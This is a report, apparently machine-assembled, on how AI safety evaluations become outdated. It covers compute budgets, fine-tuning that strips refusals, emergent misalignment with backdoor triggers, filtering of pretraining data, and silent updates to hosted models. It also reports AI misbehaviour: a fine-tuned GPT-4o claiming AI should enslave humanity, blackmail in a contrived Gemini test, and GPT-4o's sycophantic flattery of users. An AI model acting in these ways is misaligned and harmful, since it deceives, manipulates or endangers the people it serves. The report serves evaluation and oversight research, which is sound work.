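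A model can also get stuck for lack of skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, though it had the same limit of 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

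Results also depend on how a tester divides the computation among attempts. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, newer models generally gained less from separate attempts than older ones did. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, even though one correct answer among the ten was enough. Testing such models with many short runs could understate what they can do.

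There is much less evidence about teams of agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand, which shows how much computation a single request can now use. But a tester would need to know how much better the team performs than one agent with the same number of tokens, and the number of agents doesn't show that.

### Fixed test budgets and falling prices

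A tester has to divide a budget among many tasks, while an attacker can spend everything on one. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of one AISI collection, would cost about $3,550. The same money would buy 355 attempts at a single task. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the tester has about a 10% chance of seeing that task solved in five attempts. An attacker who can recognise a success is almost certain to solve it in 355.

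The same money also buys the attacker more capability over time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of the fall comes from models that need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and another used 5 million to reach the same score that December. The second model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

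At the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the money that pays for one attempt today would pay for 5 to 10 attempts in a year and 25 to 100 in two years. For a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success would rise to 10–18% after one year and 40–87% after two.

The newest and strongest models don't follow this trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found rapid price declines for cheap and mid-priced models but no steady decline for flagships.

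The cost of a fixed number of tokens has fallen across Anthropic's Opus models. Suppose a run uses 100 million tokens, of which 97 million are text the model has already processed, 2 million are new input and 1 million are output. Developers charge much less for text that their servers have stored from an earlier step. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, this run would cost about $258 on Opus 4, released in May 2025, and $86 on Opus 4.5, released that November. AISI reports a similar cost, $85, for its own runs of this length. On Opus 5.5 the run would cost about $49, and most of the saving over Opus 4.5 comes from the lower price of stored text. Even on Fable 5.2, a more expensive model, it would cost about $79, slightly less than on Opus 4.5.

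These prices are for different models, however. Opus 4 still costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so its successors' lower prices have not made its release test out of date, and the successors have release tests of their own.

The price of an existing model can still fall. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price until the end of November 2026 and now takes 30% to 40% off some requests to GPT-6.2 if the customer can wait a few hours. The discount suits repeated attempts, since nobody needs all the answers at once. Prices for open-weight models are more likely to fall because any company can run them and compete for customers. Cheaper chips and more efficient software can then lower the cost of using the same weights that the tester examined.

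A low price helps only if the model can do the task. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, so the price of one Opus 4.5 run would buy about 71. But V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5, so all 71 attempts might get stuck. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, though, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

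Testers can't match every budget that users will have later, but they can report the score at several budgets and note whether it was still rising at the largest. AISI now does this, and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Such predictions need a measure that shows partial progress. On The Last Ones, the number of completed attempts stayed at zero for every budget below 30 million tokens, so it couldn't have been used to predict results at larger budgets. The number of steps completed was already rising at budgets well below 30 million.

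## What does fine-tuning after release do to a test result?

Unlike new scaffolds or larger budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the model in use is no longer the one the tester examined. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, which many customers can afford.

### How further training changes a model

For each training example, the training software measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. This distance is called the loss. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If *θ* stands for the weights and *η* for the size of the adjustment, one step is

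$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

where the gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The same step also affects tasks that do not appear in the training data. For any other task, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{other}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{train}}.$$

Training on one task improves another if their gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. Nobody can calculate this for every request a user might make, so people find the side effects by testing the fine-tuned model.

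Suppose a software firm fine-tunes the coding model from the earlier example on its own bug reports. The model may get better at finding flaws, refuse fewer requests for help with an attack, or start behaving differently in conversations unrelated to software, where the firm wouldn't think to check. Each change would make the results of a different release test out of date.

### New skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3, the company's earlier open-weight model, with much more training after pretraining. Moonshot tested both models on writing attacks that exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that one version of K3.1 Pro solved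 90.5% after the further training.

Maier (2026) reports that the skill rose steadily in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* as training continued. Moonshot traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

This training was a much bigger effort than a customer's fine-tuning, and Moonshot has not published how much computation it took. But it started from open weights, so a well-funded outsider could have tried the same thing. K3 scored 33.3% when tested, and more training could raise that score to 90.5%.

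### Weaker refusals

The best-known evidence on refusals comes from a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

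A likely reason is that nearly every example in such a collection shows the model doing what the user asked. Training on them shifts the weights towards compliance, and few if any examples counteract this.

Those models are long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the broader finding that refusals are fragile has held up. After reviewing later work, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo safeguards that a developer adds after pretraining, at negligible cost. The 2023 result is more of a problem for honest customers, who may weaken a model's refusals without trying to and have no reason to check.

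### Changes outside the training domain

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to code with alarming claims, such as that AI should enslave humanity. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original GPT-4o never did, and less often on a wider set.

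When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same kind of code produced no such change, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly sabotage its users.

Later experiments made the effect easier to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the change, which helps a developer who has noticed the problem.

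Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted behaviours even when nothing in the training data looks wrong. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that two odd behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the teacher. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know what in the remaining data causes the behaviours, so reading through a dataset is a poor substitute for testing the model trained on it.

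### Company interfaces and open weights

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's interface, the customer uploads examples, and the company trains and hosts the fine-tuned model. The company can screen the examples, test the model before switching it on, monitor its use and withdraw it.

These checks are useful but incomplete. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmful fine-tuning could get past OpenAI's screening. Re-testing can miss misbehavior too. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and without the trigger it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time. A company with thousands of customers can't spend days or weeks on a full capability assessment of each fine-tuned model, so most of these models would get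 a short automatic test at best.

The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this after release, and doesn't know who has a copy or what they have trained it on. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models.

Open weights allow private hosting and safety research that needs access to the weights. They also let users keep a copy of the model that the provider can't alter. But developers have to consider hostile fine-tuning before release, because they can't prevent it afterwards.

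### OpenAI's worst-case test

In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

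OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two aims for the exercise. The first was to find out whether fine-tuning could bring the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. The second was to find out whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open models.

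For the first aim, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. For the second, it compared the fine-tuned model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The biology results show how misleading a test of the release version can be. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lack of refusals and access to a web browser rather than to new knowledge.

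Even so, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The fine-tuned model mismanaged its time, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Training on security puzzles did little to fix these general agent weaknesses.

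OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain, and OpenAI released it.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons the real worst case may be higher than the one they measured. Their training sets were small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

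The comparison with other open models probably errs in the other direction, overstating how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models. Such comparisons can also miss cumulative risk. A series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

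The estimate also dates from August 2025. Developers have since trained models heavily on long agent tasks, the kind gpt-oss kept failing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score suggests how much this training can matter, although the models and tests are different. An attacker who starts with gpt-oss today also has better techniques and stronger models to learn from, which OpenAI's experiment could not cover.

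### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, while filtering removes dangerous documents before training to try to keep the model from learning it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove any refusal. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

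*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the most encouraging results. Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering removed about 8–9% of the training data, according to the University of Oxford (2025). The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long.

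Maiwald and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had a suitable dataset. Filtering is far more durable than refusal training, but refusal training costs so little to remove that even a protection many times more durable can be cheap to undo.

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can also use dangerous information when someone supplies it in their context. A search tool might therefore restore some of the capability that the filter removed.

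Other language-model results are more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. The models lost about a third of their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, but found no resulting weakness when it compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

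#### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without the proteins of various groups of viruses.

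In the largest model, the filter lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. The drop was greater in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered ones improved so much with size. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and it was close to zero for some other families.

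Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. This took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining, and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed on viral proteins.

Fine-tuning on permitted data also undid part of the filter's effect. After the team trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, the model closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model improved more from the same training, so the filter still made a difference.

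The cost of recovery rose with model size, from about $15 at 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 at 3 billion, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimates also leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is small for proteins because most of the sequences are public, but could be large for other dangerous knowledge. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm.

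Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the data or to the models. Their results give some support to controlling data, since the models needed examples from a virus family to model its sequences well. Expertise is a weaker barrier than it used to be. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that capable AI agents could help more people fine-tune biological models on data the developers left out.

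#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot filtered security-related material out of the later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the filtering.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
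| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5 |

The further training had added 57.2 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or about one-sixth. Hacking is harder to separate from coding than viral proteins are from other proteins, because writing an attack draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why something fails. Most of the ability therefore probably came from training that Moonshot did not want to remove.

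Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model safe. It succeeded on this test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model and the uncut version would have scored above it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But the 81% applies to the weights as Moonshot released them. Anyone can now download those weights and fine-tune them, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the other 9.5 points.

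### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short security tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

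The estimate is less certain for the longer attacks, because AISI has fewer of them. It also may not hold for the newest closed models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them. Kimi K3 closed part of the gap soon afterwards. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

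Suppose a developer finds that a closed model is good at hacking but releases it because strong safeguards keep most attackers from using that skill. If downloadable models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the safeguards keep that level of skill out of general reach for about that long. Defenders can use that time to find and fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit. After that, attackers can download a model of similar ability. The developer's test result may still be correct, but it is no longer a good guide to what attackers can do.

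A mistaken assessment of an open-weight model does the most harm soon after release, when few other open models have the same capabilities, and matters less once stronger open models are available.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A newly released open model that someone fine-tunes for hacking could therefore match the closed models sooner than AISI estimated.

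## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check which weights they are running. Most people instead use hosted models, by sending a request with a model's name to a company's servers. The company decides what that name refers to and can change it without changing the name.

### What can change behind a name

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls everything that could affect a hosted model's tested behaviour its configuration. This includes the weights, which a provider might fine-tune again or store at lower numerical precision. Lower precision makes the model cheaper to run and can slightly alter its answers. The provider also writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request, and can reword it within hours. It can make filters stricter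 or looser, and add tools that give the model new abilities. In a product with several models, a router picks which one answers each question, so a new routing rule can give a user a weaker or stronger model even if the models themselves haven't changed. If the product remembers earlier conversations, two people using the same version on the same day may see different behaviour.

Some of these changes are unintended by the developer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system prompts into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. That year, faults in Anthropic's servers also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the faults. At worst, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic hadn't meant to change anything, so it had no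 update to announce or re-test.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Providers can have good reasons for such changes, such as quickly blocking a newly discovered way around a model's refusals, but a published test result may then no longer describe what people are using.

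### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. With an alias, customers get better versions without editing their software, but they also get changes they didn't ask for.

The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. The dates come from DeepSeek's *Change Log*.

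| Date | Version behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

Some of the ten updates were large. The March 2025 release raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek gave each update a version name and a date, so none was silent. But someone using another company's app built on deepseek-chat would probably never have seen the log.

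DeepSeek pointed the alias to an eleventh version in April 2026 and scheduled it to end that July. DeepSeek also changes which models its newer names refer to. On 31 July, customers who requested deepseek-v4-flash began to get a version that scored 76.7 on CyberGym, a security benchmark. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired that model and temporarily redirected the name to V4.1 Flash, which scored 88.1. A customer's software could have switched to the higher-scoring model without any change to its code.

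Even a dated model name may not always refer to the same configuration. OpenAI's older API attaches a system fingerprint to each answer, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one prompt under six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The most consistent snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and its most common one appeared in only 18.8% of answers. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

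Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that requests to a dated model name don't always reach the same configuration. But the experiment doesn't show that the models behaved differently, because OpenAI has not publicly explained exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new fingerprint might only mean that a request reached a different group of servers. The result does show that customers can't use the fingerprint to check whether a model has changed, and OpenAI now lists it as deprecated.

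### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models from several developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and whether an outsider can trace a safety result to a particular version. Four further questions apply only to hosts.

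One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Whenever all the companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched archived pages, technical documentation and system card appendices for counterexamples.

The nine companies scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI scored highest, with 23.

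| What an outsider can find | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---:|
| Version or date in model names | 9 |
| Public change log or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can choose | 5 |
| List of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1 |
| Way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

The companies publish many safety results, and six of the nine compare the safety of successive versions. Outsiders, however, cannot check whether the model being served is the one that produced those results. A reply from the server may include a version name, but the customer has to trust that the company reports it accurately.

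Anthropic is the only company that names the tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states in its system card for Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released version, but some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those figures are harder to trace to the product but more useful for judging danger. A company can make its results both traceable and useful for judging danger by reporting the released version's score next to the maximum.

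The change logs cover launches and prices much better than changes in how existing models behave. Only three or four companies document behaviour changes (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot is running, so the results of a test through the API may not apply to the chatbot.

A model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own interface does not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

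#### A worked example: GPT-5

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for variants called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not match the variants to snapshots, so an auditor who wants to repeat OpenAI's tests can't tell which snapshot produced the published scores.

If the auditor picks one and gets a worse result, public information would not show whether OpenAI's figure was wrong, the auditor's method differed from OpenAI's, or the two had tested different versions.

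#### Contract terms

An auditor may also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found terms in six of the nine companies' contracts that restrict outside benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest overall percentage score on the scorecard, bans using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them.

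Counting both kinds together probably overstates the obstacle for a university or government institute, which isn't building a rival product. But a company can interpret a vague clause as it likes. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

#### Can a company prove what it is serving?

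Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. An evaluator can record the hash of the version tested and request that version later. Abraham and Bucknall see this as evidence that companies could tie test results to fixed versions if they chose to.

Replicate identifies model versions by hash, which is good evidence that fixed versions are practical, but the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method, called attestation, in which the model runs inside a protected area of the hardware. Each answer carries a signature, backed by the hardware, that ties it to particular weights, software and settings. Any change to the configuration would show up in the record.

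Attestation needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a key-management system, which doesn't yet exist for commercial AI services. It also fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. It would prove only which configuration is running, so somebody would still have to test it.

#### Limits of the scorecard

The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company changed a model in secret. Abraham and Bucknall did not measure how often silent updates happen, and their clearest example of a name that came to point to a different model, deepseek-chat, comes from DeepSeek's own public log. They also did not measure how closely a second scorer would have agreed with the first. Meta's service was open only to a limited group for part of the study, which made some of its answers hard to check. The scores describe one period in 2026, and companies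 can rewrite their documentation at any time.

The strictest question on the scorecard may also require something testers don't want. For capability tests, they often request a version without refusals, and the company would then need to document how that version differs from the served one. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for disclosure and re-testing, and legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith.

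### The dispute over GPT-4's answers

In 2023 many users thought that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots on the same questions and seemed to confirm this. GPT-4 correctly identified whether a number was prime 84% of the time in March and 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

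The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt instructed it to think step by step. Its responses averaged about four characters, down from 638 in the March version, and its answer was almost always no.

The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Even when the March version listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't try them. Because the original test contained only primes, the change of guess looked like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour, and that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

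The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. This answers the complaint about using only primes, but many of the composites are easy to identify. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a factor below 30. A model could score about 84% on the revised set by rejecting every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 and calling the rest prime, so the March result doesn't show that GPT-4 was really testing for divisors.

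A second task gives better evidence that the model had lost something useful. Chen and colleagues asked it to count the numbers in a short range that have a certain arithmetical property. Accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 35% in the June version, which again left out its working. The March version had scored only about 27% when the prompt did not ask for working. A different prompt might have got the June version to reason again, which would mean it still had the capability.

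Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this is little comfort to a customer whose software depends on the old prompt. A tester who reused that prompt in June would also have measured a large drop in performance and might easily have reported it as a drop in capability.

### The GPT-4o update that became sycophantic

OpenAI repeatedly updates the models in ChatGPT without changing their names. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. One of these, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

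OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new rewards weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

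OpenAI had tested the update before release. Results on its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and a small share of real users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and there was no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

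By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old version, the new version, the new version with a different system prompt, and the old version again. Researchers who tested it through ChatGPT that week could easily have mixed results from different versions.

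OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on, along with their known limitations.

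OpenAI did re-test, but its tests covered other things, so a rule that only required re-testing after every update would not have prevented this. An announcement might have helped outsiders, who would at least have known there was a new version to examine.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 seems to have differed from the tested version on the day it was released in December 2024. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on some tests in its system card. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon replied that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier version that was worse at following instructions. Roon added that the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

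In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the card carried o1's name and was supposed to show whether o1 was dangerous. Testing a weaker version is particularly unhelpful for that purpose, because the released model could have a dangerous ability that the tested one lacked. Roon explained that rapid progress meant the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify safety rather than show off capability. But a developer certifying safety has even more reason to test the stronger version.

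The evidence for the mismatch is one employee's social media posts, which refer to the dangerous-capability tests. Zvi extends the complaint to most of the card, including the refusal tests, but this is less certain. OpenAI gave no substantive answer when Zvi asked which results applied to the released model.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can look for changes in a model by sending it the same queries at regular intervals and comparing the answers. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and running a full benchmark every day is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues address this by choosing queries that are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model.

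Before it writes a token, a model gives every possible token a score. If the two best tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the odds between them are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T},$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. When *T* is close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the higher score. If the scores are exactly tied, it picks each about half the time. Now suppose that *T* is 0.001 and an update raises one of the tied scores by just 0.01. The odds go from even to about 22,000 to 1, and anyone who repeats the query a few times will see one of the two answers vanish.

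Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and small variations in the servers produce enough of them. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later collect three more answers to each.

They first tried the method on nine small open models that they had altered. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it ranked the altered one as more suspicious about 87% of the time, even when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with about $67 for the best earlier method that needs only the model's answers, at similar accuracy across all the alterations.

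They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a model with twice as many parameters. Most of the services were cheap, so this rate may not hold for the leading companies' best models.

Other methods need more information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a detector that can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs the probabilities behind the answers. Only 23% of the services reachable through a large marketplace returned these. For open-weight models, an outsider can compare a host's answers with those from the original weights. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) reports that in summer 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the weights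 Meta had released.

An alarm from such a detector doesn't identify the cause, which could be new weights, a reworded system prompt or a different type of chip. It also doesn't show whether the change matters, since one step of fine-tuning can set it off but is unlikely to affect any safety result. The detector takes few resources to run, so outsiders can still use it to decide when a proper test is due.

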